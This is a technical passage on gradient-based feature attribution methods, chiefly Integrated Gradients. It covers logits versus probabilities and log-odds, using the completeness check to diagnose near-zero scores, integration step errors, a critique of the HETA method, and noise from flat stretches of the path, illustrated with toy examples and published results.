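The number t can itself depend on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can therefore add any function g(x) to all the logits without changing any prediction or the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

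In the two-feature classifier with logits 20(x1 + x2 − 1) and 0, adding g = −20x1 to both logits changes them to 20(x2 − 1) and −20x1. The difference between the logits stays the same, so the probabilities do too. But the logit of the class of interest no longer depends on x1, so x1 scores 0 while x2 scores 20. The score for x1 is a false negative, even though the model has no flat region. Setting g to 100 · x3 instead produces a false positive, because x3 scores 100 but has no effect on the prediction.

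The developer won't catch the error by ablating x1 and measuring the change in the same logit, because setting x1 to 0 leaves 20(x2 − 1) unchanged. For tests that delete pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied this manipulation to VGG19, an image classifier. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which weights each activation map in a late layer by its average gradient and sums the maps into a coarse heatmap. They changed every logit by adding ten times the total activity in the upper-left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM computed from the logits then highlighted the upper-left corner whether the photograph showed a football, a maze or a dog. The heatmaps computed from probabilities stayed the same. Further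 training would not remove the added term, because the term does not affect the loss.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how subtracting a constant from the weights behind a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM, can turn positive weights negative. Regions that the map used to highlight then disappear, even though the model's probabilities don't change.

These deliberate manipulations don't show that ordinary training produces misleading logits. Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if nothing in the loss controls g. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. The gradient maps became better explanations when they trained networks to improve that model, and worse ones when they made the model worse. They conjecture that ordinary training improves the model by accident. If so,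 a logit gradient may look sensible partly because it reflects what a typical dog looks like, and not only what made the network choose "dog" over "wolf".

### Why differences and log-odds are safer

Subtracting one logit from another removes the added function:

(z₁ + g) − (z₂ + g) = z₁ − z₂.

The log-odds of a class c against all the others have the same protection. With more than two classes they are

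z_c − log Σ e^(z_j), where the sum runs over every class except c.

Adding g to every logit raises both terms of the log-odds by g, so g cancels. In the two-feature classifier, the log-odds gradient for each feature is 20 whatever g is.

A network with a single sigmoid output has only one logit, which is already the log-odds. The objection therefore doesn't apply to *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), which computes IG on the logit of a two-class model to avoid the sigmoid's flat ends.

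With several classes, the gradient of the probability also involves the rival logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a formula that one can rearrange as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_j · ∂z_j/∂x), where the sum runs over all classes.

The sum is an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. When p_c is near 1, this average is almost equal to the gradient of z_c, so subtracting it from that gradient leaves almost nothing. The log-odds gradient subtracts an average over only the other classes, with weights that add up to 1 however small those classes' probabilities are, so it doesn't shrink just because the model is confident.

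The gradient of the probability p_c is p_c(1 − p_c) times the gradient of the log-odds, and the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p_c times the gradient of the log-odds. At a single input, these factors are the same for every feature, so all three gradients point in the same direction and rank the features identically, apart from rounding error. Only the plain logit can give a different ranking, because it does not depend on the other classes' logits.

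Switching from probability to log-odds makes the scores larger but doesn't change which features rank highest. For the photograph that Inception classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938, the log-odds gradient is about 160 times the probability gradient at every pixel, so if the probability map highlighted the wrong areas, the log-odds map would highlight them too.

The choice between log-odds and a difference of two logits depends on the question. A difference explains why the model preferred one class to another, but the user has to choose the rival class. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this difference equals the log-odds between the two answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace activations inside language models, warns that the difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or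 because the wrong one's fell. The log-odds of a class against all others need no chosen rival. It is best to compute them directly from the logits, because log(p/(1 − p)) divides by zero when the probability p has rounded to 1.

### Tests of logits against probabilities

Experiments on images give conflicting results about which output works better. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because the loss depends on them and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that sample the gradient only at the input, where the probability may be flat. They also tried log-probabilities and mostly saw no noticeable difference from probabilities. This is mathematically expected for Grad-CAM, because the two gradients differ by a constant factor that disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display.

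Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their benchmark, BackX, uses classifiers with a backdoor, which makes them predict a class the attacker chose whenever an image contains a certain trigger pattern. The trigger decides the prediction, so its pixels should get the highest scores. BackX replaces the top-scoring pixels with those of the clean image, then records how often the network still predicts the attacker's class and what share of the trigger the replaced pixels covered.

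Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on three image datasets:

- Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a related method, did better on probabilities.
- IG and three other methods that average gradients along a path did better on logits.
- The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a guided form of Grad-CAM had no consistent preference when the test was whether the attack still worked.
- Logits helped both the path methods and the gradient methods to find more of the trigger.

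These preferences held whether Yang and colleagues measured the recovery of the prediction in logits or in probabilities. The gap between the outputs narrowed as the number of classes grew, which they attribute to softmax spreading probability over more classes. But the three datasets also differ in image size and subject, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

The result for Grad-CAM makes sense if the gradient's direction matters more than its size. The probability's gradient subtracts what the predicted class shares with its rivals, and rescaling the heatmap compensates for the gradient's small size. A flat probability would then harm Grad-CAM mainly when rounding has set terms in the gradient to zero.

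The evidence on path methods conflicts. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching its path method from probabilities to logits lowered the method's benchmark score in all nine dataset-classifier combinations, by 0.13 on average. It used a different benchmark from BackX, so the two results don't show which output is better in general.

The choice of output also affects attributions for language models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied IG to the same generated words using the logit, the log-probability and the probability as the output. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Even log-probability and probability gave different rankings, because their gradients differ by a factor of p, which changes along the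 path. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since Nguyen used bfloat16 and a model on which IG's scores were far from satisfying completeness.

None of these comparisons includes the log-odds against all other classes. BackX comes closest, with an output that contrasts one class with the others. That output did about as well as the preferred output for FullGrad and the path methods, but not for Grad-CAM or the gradient methods.

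### Log-odds in attribution to training data

The clearest test of log-odds concerns a different problem, attribution to training data. Methods for this task score the documents a model learned from, not the features of its input, and they use gradients with respect to the model's weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the same factor appears there:

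gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

A document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens. If the model has learned a fact well, it assigns the token that states the fact a probability p close to 1, so that token's cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. Less predictable tokens then dominate the document's score, even if they are unrelated to the fact.

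Yu and colleagues taught a language model invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value, so they knew which documents contained each fact. They then asked the model about a fact and checked how many of its documents an attribution method ranked at the top. One method simply multiplies the query's gradient by each document's gradient and adds up the products. In a test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and misleading documents that imitated the questions, it found these shares of the right documents:

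| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens counted | Only the ten highest-scoring tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised the share by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, so the gain can't be attributed to log-odds alone. On an existing benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the TRAK method, changing only the loss to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%, so log-odds had identified documents the model relied on much more.

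These gains don't carry over directly to input features. For one prediction at one input, 1 − p multiplies every feature's score equally, so it can't change the features' order. It can change the order when a score adds up gradients with different values of p, as a document score does. The same happens when a user explains a whole generated sentence using the gradient of its total log-probability. The words the model was most sure of then contribute almost nothing to the scores, even if the user wants those words explained.

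## When the whole path from the baseline is flat

A flat region at the input does not harm IG if the path from the baseline crosses a slope. But IG sometimes returns near-zero scores for every feature. Completeness helps a developer find out why, because it fixes the sum of the scores.

### Why the scores add up

Write γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) for the point that lies a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. As α grows, feature i moves at the speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

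dF(γ(α))/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls this rate the path derivative. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes the IG score of one feature. The result is completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

The theorem does not hold for functions that jump, so Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous and its partial derivatives to be continuous almost everywhere. They note that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling layers meet this condition. The condition is slightly too weak, because the Cantor function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its IG score would be 0. Standard layers cannot produce such a function.

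Completeness is a theorem about IG, so scores that violate it contain a numerical error or come from a function that the theorem does not cover. Whether an attribution method needs completeness is disputed, but the dispute matters little for diagnosing a zero score. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists completeness among the axioms that favour IG for measuring how strongly parts of a network interact. One commenter objected that completeness isn't a desirable property and that the derivative at the baseline shouldn't count in an explanation. A reply argued that scores without a fixed total are hardly attributions.

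### Comparing the sum with the change in output

Let D be the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), and let S be the sum of the computed scores. D costs two runs of the model. Together with the single scores, these two numbers narrow down the cause of a near-zero result:

| Change in output D | Sum of scores S | Single scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | The output is the same at both ends of the path |
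| Near 0 | Near 0 | Large, with opposite signs | The features' contributions cancel |
| Large | Near 0 | Near 0 | The sampled points missed a narrow jump, or the function is a step |
| Large | Close to D | Near 0 | Very many features share the change |

The last row describes a case where nothing is wrong. If a change of 1 in the model's output is divided among the 150,528 values of a colour image, the average score is 0.0000066, which prints as 0.0000. The comparison should therefore use the sum of the scores, not how small the individual scores look.

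### The same output at both ends

IG's scores for the two-feature classifier, sigmoid(20(x1 + x2 − 1)), depend heavily on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), IG splits the rise in probability equally, giving each feature 0.5. If the baseline is (0.8, 0.8) instead, the log-odds there are already 12 and the probability is 0.999994, so the entire path lies in the flat region. D is then 0.000006, and each feature scores 0.000003.

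Both pairs of scores are correct. One pair divides between the features the effect of raising them from 0 to 1, and the other divides the effect of raising them from 0.8 to 1, which hardly changes the probability. Using more steps would not enlarge the 0.000003, because it is the exact value of the integral. Attributing the log-odds instead of the probability would help here, because the log-odds still rise from 12 to 20 along the short path, which gives each feature a score of 4. If the hidden layers were flat along the path, the log-odds would not change either, and only another baseline would help.

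Equal outputs at the baseline and the input do not guarantee that the gradients are zero along the path. For F = x1 − x2, the output stays at 0 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the scores are 1 and −1. These sum to 0, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that neither feature matters. Apollo Research had a similar problem when combining scores over many inputs, because positive and negative attributions could cancel. It chose the root mean square of the scores, which avoids the cancellation, but the combined score no longer satisfies completeness.

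The baseline and the input can also have equal outputs without the user noticing. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains a language-model classifier's uncertainty about its answer to a multiple-choice question, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In one invented medical case, adding a test result to the question lowered the uncertainty by 0.479. *XU-RS* explains this drop using the question without the test result as the baseline.

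The two texts differed in length, and IG needs a baseline with the same number of tokens, so Achara and colleagues lined up the matching parts, filled the gaps with padding, and kept the position information of the longer text. This preparation changed the model's uncertainty on the baseline so much that the difference to explain went from −0.479 to +0.0026. The IG scores added up to +0.0027, so the integration was almost perfect, but the scores no longer explained the drop. In their four test cases, the preparation shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54.

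This problem can be detected without computing any attributions, by running the model on the baseline before and after the preparation. It is not apparent from the scores themselves. In the same case, the eight tokens of the test result received 52.6% of the total score magnitude, and one of them ranked first, even though the signed scores added up to almost nothing.

### Steps that miss a narrow jump

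Software cannot take the gradient at every point of the path, so Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and average the gradients at the end of each step, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between S and D for such a sum is exactly the numerical integration error.

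That error can swallow an entire score. Take

F(x) = sigmoid(10000(x − 0.505)),

with baseline 0 and input 1. The output goes from practically 0 to practically 1, so the true score is 1. But almost the whole rise happens within 0.0012 of the path, around x = 0.505. With fifty steps, the points nearest to the jump are 0.50 and 0.52. At 0.50 the slope is about 2 · 10^(−18), and at 0.52 it is far smaller. The computed score is practically 0, while D is 1.

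More steps repair this, but not smoothly:

| Steps | Sampled point nearest to 0.505 | Computed score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5000 | 0.000000 |
| 200 | 0.5050 | 12.5 |
| 300 | 0.5033 and 0.5067 | 0.000004 |
| 1,000 | 0.5050 | 2.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.5050 | 1.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.5050 | 1.002 |

With 200 steps, one point falls on the steepest part of the jump, where the slope is 2,500, and the sum applies that slope to a whole step. With 300 steps, the points miss the jump again. The score becomes stable only when the spacing is small compared with the jump's width. A user who tried 50 steps and then 300 would see two zeros and might think the result had converged. Comparing either zero with D would show that it had not.

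Real networks are usually much smoother than this function. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought S within 5% of D, though they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Recent measurements are often better:

- *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied IG to a weather model, where only four steps recovered 99.42% of a shift in predicted temperature.
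- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) scored routes through an image classifier by a similar integral. On 1,012 images, the gap was already below 1% of the output difference at the smallest number of steps.
- *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.003 for IG on a dataset with 6,941 features. However, the largest gap was about 211,000 times the smallest.

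The spread in the last result is a reason to check each explanation separately, since a good median can hide poor worst cases. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, observe that most earlier work on IG overlooked the number of steps and left the choice vague.

### Placing the steps where the output changes

A program can add steps only where they are needed, and the outputs along the path are more useful than the gradients for finding those places. The gradient returns to zero after a jump, but the output stays at its new level, so the program can detect the jump by comparing outputs even at widely spaced points.

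*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) places gradient samples in two passes. The first pass runs the model at evenly spaced points along the path and records how much the output rises in each interval. The second distributes the gradient samples over the intervals in proportion to the rise. For the steep sigmoid, with fifty evenly spaced points, the output is near 0 at x = 0.50 and near 1 at x = 0.52, so all the gradient samples go between these two points. A hundred samples there lie 0.0002 apart and give a score of 1.002, the same as 5,000 even steps over the whole path.

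For one photograph, the procedure of Walker and colleagues put 31 of 50 samples in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. With their own variant of IG, which gives more weight to the steep parts of the path, 50 samples placed this way gave a map as good as one from 600 even steps. They found only a minor effect for ordinary IG, which suggests that even steps seldom missed the important part of the path in the image classifiers they tested.

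The comparison of S with D does not apply to such variants. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* shows that a method that weights parts of the path differently is in general no longer complete, so its scores can fail to add up to D even without numerical error.

Other methods save steps in ordinary IG. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reached each of its target gaps in fewer steps than even spacing. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses about 1% of the images to estimate where the gradients change fastest, then applies the same sampling points to the whole dataset. This avoids a first pass for each image, but fixed points may miss the jump in an image that differs from the average.

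Feng and colleagues remove the error by changing the network. Their network for graph data uses only linear operations and squares, so its logit is a polynomial in the input. Each of its L blocks can double the degree, so the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates such a polynomial exactly from 2^(L−1) points. For their four-block network, eight points reduced the gap to the level of rounding error. The network's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary network's on all five datasets. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with ReLUs or to softmax probabilities, so it can't help with a model already in use.

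### When the sum is right and the scores are wrong

S can match D even when the individual scores are wrong. Let s(x) be the steep sigmoid from above, and consider F = s(x1) − s(x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The true scores are 1 and −1, but fifty evenly spaced steps miss both jumps and give 0 for each. Because D is also 0, the check passes, and the result looks like the harmless case of equal outputs. Placing steps according to the output does not help, because the two jumps cancel and the output is 0 along the whole path. Ablation reveals the error, because setting x1 alone to 0 lowers the output from 0 to −1.

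Achara and colleagues warn of the same weakness in language models, where errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum. They also found that stable rankings are poor evidence of accuracy. In four test cases, they ran a variant of IG that draws baselines and path points at random, then repeated it with more samples. With ordinary training questions as baselines, the ranking of the tokens hardly changed (median correlation 0.995), but the scores changed by 16% and their sum missed D by a median of 0.065. With an all-zero baseline, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.984, but the sum missed D by a median of 0.64.

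Denser integration solved the problem where Achara and colleagues had enough compute for it. For one case with 128 baselines, they used 512 path points for most baselines and 2,048 for the five that needed more. They checked the gap for each baseline separately before averaging, so that errors of opposite sign would not cancel out.

### Functions that jump

Changing the number or spacing of steps doesn't help if the model is a step function. Take the hard threshold that returns 1 when x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), D is 1, but S is 0 with fifty steps or five million, because there is no slope to sample. A two-pass method would locate the jump correctly but still sample only zero gradients on both sides of it.

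A search of the outputs can distinguish a step from a steep continuous rise, which D and S alone cannot do. The search starts with two neighbouring points that have different outputs, runs the model halfway between them, keeps the half in which the output changes, and repeats. For the steep sigmoid, the interval from 0.50 to 0.52 shrinks to 0.50 to 0.51, and the next midpoint, 0.505, has an output of 0.5, so the function has a slope that smaller steps can find. For the hard threshold, every output is 0 or 1 however close the two points are.

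On a computer, the distinction between the two is blurred. Hao's bracket network, for which IG gave only zeros, is mathematically continuous, but its output changes over such a narrow interval that in practice it behaves like a step function.

Steps are common in systems that surround a model with fixed rules. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses the programs that banks use to forecast loan losses. These programs often sort even continuous quantities, such as balances, into discrete buckets before the calculation. A change in a balance then has no effect unless it crosses the edge of a bucket, where the forecast jumps. Some components of these programs do not provide derivatives.

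For such functions, one remedy is to stop using gradients and instead switch features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the changes in output. With the hard threshold, raising x1 first changes nothing, because 1 + 0 does not exceed 1, and raising x2 then increases the output to 1. In the other order, x1 gets credit for the whole change. The average is 0.5 for each feature, as symmetry requires. The number of orders grows very quickly, so with many features one has to sample them, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order takes one run per feature. Another option is to replace the threshold with a sigmoid and apply IG to that. This explains the replacement, which may differ from the original near the threshold.

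### The flat-path argument for HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use a flat path to argue that IG needs help from other signals. Their example is

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2),

with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). Along the path, the ReLU's input rises from −4 to −2. It is negative throughout, so the output and the gradient are 0 at every point, and IG gives both features a score of 0. Yet the features can influence the output, because at (2.1, 0) it is 0.1. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that IG can miss influence when its path stays in a flat region.

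The calculation is right, but it does not show an error in IG. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to divide between the features, and each correctly scores 0. Ablation also gives 0, since setting one or both features of (0, 0) to −1 leaves the output at 0, so by this standard the scores are not false negatives.

The evidence that x1 matters comes from (2.1, 0), which is not on the path. A comparison meant to explain the output there should include that point. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2.1, 0), the path crosses the ReLU's threshold at α = 0.952, and IG gives x1 a score of 0.1, which is the whole change in output. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that IG succeeds when the path crosses the threshold. The fault in their example therefore lies in the choice of the two points, not in how IG attributes the change in output from one to the other.

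### What HETA adds

HETA scores how much each token in a text contributes to a language model's next token. Its formula is

score of token i = Mᵢ · (β · Sᵢ + γ · Iᵢ).

- Sᵢ measures curvature, or how strongly the gradient itself changes when the token's numbers change. Pramanik and colleagues take it from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the next token's log-probability. The full table would be far too large, so they estimate the relevant part with random vectors.
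- Iᵢ is a masking term. It masks the token, runs the model again, and measures how far the probabilities for the next token move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
- Mᵢ is a gate between 0 and 1. It follows the model's attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, and estimates how much information flows from token i to the predicted position.

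The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments. The masking term is a form of ablation, so HETA combines a gradient-like signal with a type of test researchers use to check gradients.

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 short texts with a known distractor. Each begins with a passage from a story, continues with one containing the answer to a science question, and ends with that question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 separately marked the tokens needed for the answer, and only tokens marked by both counted as evidence. On 200 texts that two human experts also labelled, 93% of the marked tokens were right, and they included 88% of the tokens the experts chose.

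The benchmark score, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is the total score on the marked tokens minus the total score on the story. Pramanik and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore tokens in the order of their scores, and a test called Soft-NC, which perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures the shift in the model's output. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with ReAgent as an example of a method that does not use gradients:

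| Method | DSA | Soft-NC | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.34 | 1.87 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| ReAgent | 3.60 | 1.68 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| HETA | 4.80 | 10.3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

HETA came first on every measure, but the size of its lead is hard to judge. By the paper's definition, the scores for each text add up to 1, and HETA's are never negative, so its DSA could not exceed 1. Yet the reported values for four models range from 4.25 to 5.10. The story also always comes before the science passage, so a method that favours recent tokens would do well. On the deletion and insertion tests, the lead over IG is much smaller than on Soft-NC, and another method, GiLOT, almost matched HETA with 0.59 and 0.49. HETA also has an advantage on deletion tests because its masking term measures nearly the same thing.

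Pramanik and colleagues also don't report the baseline or the number of steps they used for IG in their comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether the low IG scores come from equal outputs, missed jumps or something else.

Some of their experiments do isolate the curvature term. When they replaced it with squared gradients, agreement with the marked tokens fell from 0.89 to 0.81, so curvature contributed something that gradients did not. In another test, they swapped internal values between two texts and checked whether a token from the evidence was among the top five. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 77% without curvature, 73% without masking, and 70% without the gate. Curvature therefore helped, but less than the other two parts. None of the tests looked separately at tokens with flat gradients, so the gains do not show that curvature recovers information that gradients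 miss in flat regions.

### Why curvature is also zero in a flat region

Pramanik and colleagues write that second-order methods "remain informative even when gradients vanish". This is true at a smooth peak. The function 4x(1 − x) has a slope of 0 at x = 0.5, but its curvature there is −8. The second-order estimate of the change in output from x = 0.5 to x = 0 is ½ · (−8) · 0.5² = −1, which equals the actual change.

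In a flat region, the gradient is zero at the input and at all nearby points, so the curvature is zero too. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), every second derivative at (0, 0) is 0, and masking either feature with 0 or −1 leaves the output at 0. Both of the terms HETA adds are therefore zero in the example that motivates them.

Language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so their curvature is rarely exactly zero, but it can shrink along with the gradient. Pramanik and colleagues mention the smooth function log(1 + e^z), which is nearly flat for very negative z. At z = −10, its slope and curvature are both about 0.000045. When the model is confident, the log-probability that HETA uses is also nearly flat. At a probability of 0.9999, its slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.0001 and its curvature is −0.0001.

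Adding curvature can recover very little of the actual change in a model's output, as the two-feature classifier shows. At (1, 1), the gradient predicts that setting x1 to 0 will lower the probability by 0.00000004. Adding the curvature raises the predicted drop to 0.0000005, but the actual drop is 0.5.

The theoretical argument for HETA does not cover this case. It uses the curvature at an unspecified point between the masked input and the original one, but the method computes the curvature at the original input. In the classifier, the curvature reaches a magnitude of 38 between (1, 1) and (0, 1), but at (1, 1) it is only 0.0000008. Pramanik and colleagues remark that curvature is least needed in flat directions, because the gradient makes little error there. That holds only if the function stays flat all the way to the masked input. If it is flat only near the original input, as in the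 classifier, only HETA's masking term can detect the drop.

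## Flat stretches of a path that add noise

A path that crosses the steep part of the output can still give a poor explanation. Where the output is flat along the path, individual features may have large gradients that cancel each other. IG still adds these gradients to the features' scores, so the scores become noisy rather than close to zero.

### Flat output with large gradients

As with x1 − x2, the products of each input's gradient and its displacement, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, can sum to zero along the whole path. If the gradient is (3, −3) everywhere on the path and the displacement is (1, 1), the output doesn't change, but IG gives scores of 3 and −3.

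A small addition to the two-feature classifier F has this effect:

G(x1, x2) = F(x1, x2) + 0.1 · sin(30(x1 − x2))

The added ripple never exceeds 0.1 in size and is zero wherever x1 equals x2. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 as before on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But the ripple has a gradient of (3, −3) at every point of that path, which changes IG's scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 3.5 and −2.5. These scores still sum to 1, so they pass the completeness check. In ablation, by contrast, setting x1 to 0 lowers G by 0.40, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 0.60.

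Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) brightened a photograph from black and found that the output hardly changed after 30% brightness, while the gradient stayed large. They explain that an image on the path can have close neighbours with much higher or lower predictions, so the function is steep in directions off the path. The gradients at different points also tended to be similar, so they accumulated instead of averaging out.

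Gradients that cancel can reflect real effects of the features. If the linear term 3(x1 − x2) replaces the ripple, the outputs and gradients on the path stay the same, and IG again gives 3.5 and −2.5. This time ablation gives the same scores, because setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 3.5 and setting x2 to 0 raises it by 2.5. Telling the two functions apart requires evaluating them at inputs off the path.

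### How much the plateau contributes

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much the flat part of the path contributes to IG. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, three classifiers, an all-zero baseline and 200 steps. They computed attributions for the logit of the labelled class, so softmax did not cause the flatness.

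For each photograph, they found the first point on the path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and split the integral there. By completeness, the scores before the split add up to 90% of the change in output, and those after it add up to 10%. If the size of the scores were proportional to the change in output, the second set would be about one ninth as large as the first.

| Average | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
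|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split on the path | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| Size of the scores after the split, relative to before | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity of the two sets of scores | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity of full IG with the scores before the split | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of full IG with the scores after the split | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

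In Inception-v3, the scores from the plateau were 2.48 times as large as those from the rise, measured by the square root of the sum of squared scores. The two sets had low cosine similarity, which is 1 when sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The full IG map resembled the plateau's scores more closely than the rise's.

The plateau's length is part of the reason. Individual gradients were smaller on the plateau, but in Inception-v3 it took up 72% of the path on average. Length explains less in VGG-19, where the plateau and the rest of the path were about equally long. With the split at 99% of the rise, the size ratio fell to 1.57 for Inception-v3, 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19.

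Miglani and colleagues then compared the quality of the scores in two ways. To test faithfulness, they set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. An area of 0 means the ranking is useless. To test stability, they added small random changes to the photograph and recorded the largest resulting change in the scores, relative to the size of the scores.

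| Test | Network | Before the split | After the split | Full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (higher is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Change in scores (lower is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

The scores from before the split did best every time, but their area was only 10% to 17% larger than full IG's. The plateau's scores had more than half the area of the scores from the rise, so they were not pure noise. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along the path, because the map alone does not show which part of the path its scores came from.

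### Cutting the path

The simplest fix, Left IG, keeps only the scores from before the split. It needs no new gradients, but it drops the last 10% of the change in output, and the user has to choose the threshold.

Left IG also keeps any flat stretch at the start of the path. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) averaged the output over 100 photographs and found flat stretches before and after the rise. In the rippled classifier, the output stays near 0 for almost half the path. Left IG cuts the path at α = 0.555, so more than half of the ripple's contribution remains.

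### Weighting by the change in output

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), the variant for which Walker and colleagues designed their two-pass sampling, multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

IDG weights each gradient by dF/dα, which is zero where the output is flat, so the gradients there add nothing. However, this weighting can break completeness, because the scores need not add up to the change in output. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* gives the sum of the scores for any weight g(α) as the integral of g(α) · dF/dα, which for IDG is the integral of (dF/dα)². For F = 2x from 0 to 1, the score is 2 · 2 = 4, although the output rises by only 2. Walker and colleagues state that IDG satisfies completeness when the output never falls along the path, but this example contradicts them.

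Squaring the slope also counts a fall in output as a rise. For 4x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, IG gives a score of 0 because the rise and fall cancel, while IDG gives 5.33.

Walker and colleagues tested IDG on 5,000 photographs and three classifiers. The deletion test blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so a lower score is better. The insertion test adds those pixels first to a blurred image, so a higher score is better. On ResNet-101, the deletion scores were 0.181 for IG, 0.148 for Left IG and 0.108 for IDG, and the insertion scores were 0.498, 0.535 and 0.592. Some of this gain came from better sample placement. In a separate comparison, the deletion score fell from 0.167 to 0.146 with better placement alone, to 0.135 with weighting alone, and to 0.110 with both.

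### Sharing out each step's change

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, proposed, works on the individual steps of a path. It splits each step into a part that follows the gradient and a remainder. To a first approximation the output doesn't change along the remainder, so IDGI discards it as noise. If the output changes by d during a step and gᵢ is the gradient of feature i at its start, then

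contribution of the step to feature i = d · gᵢ² / Σ gⱼ²

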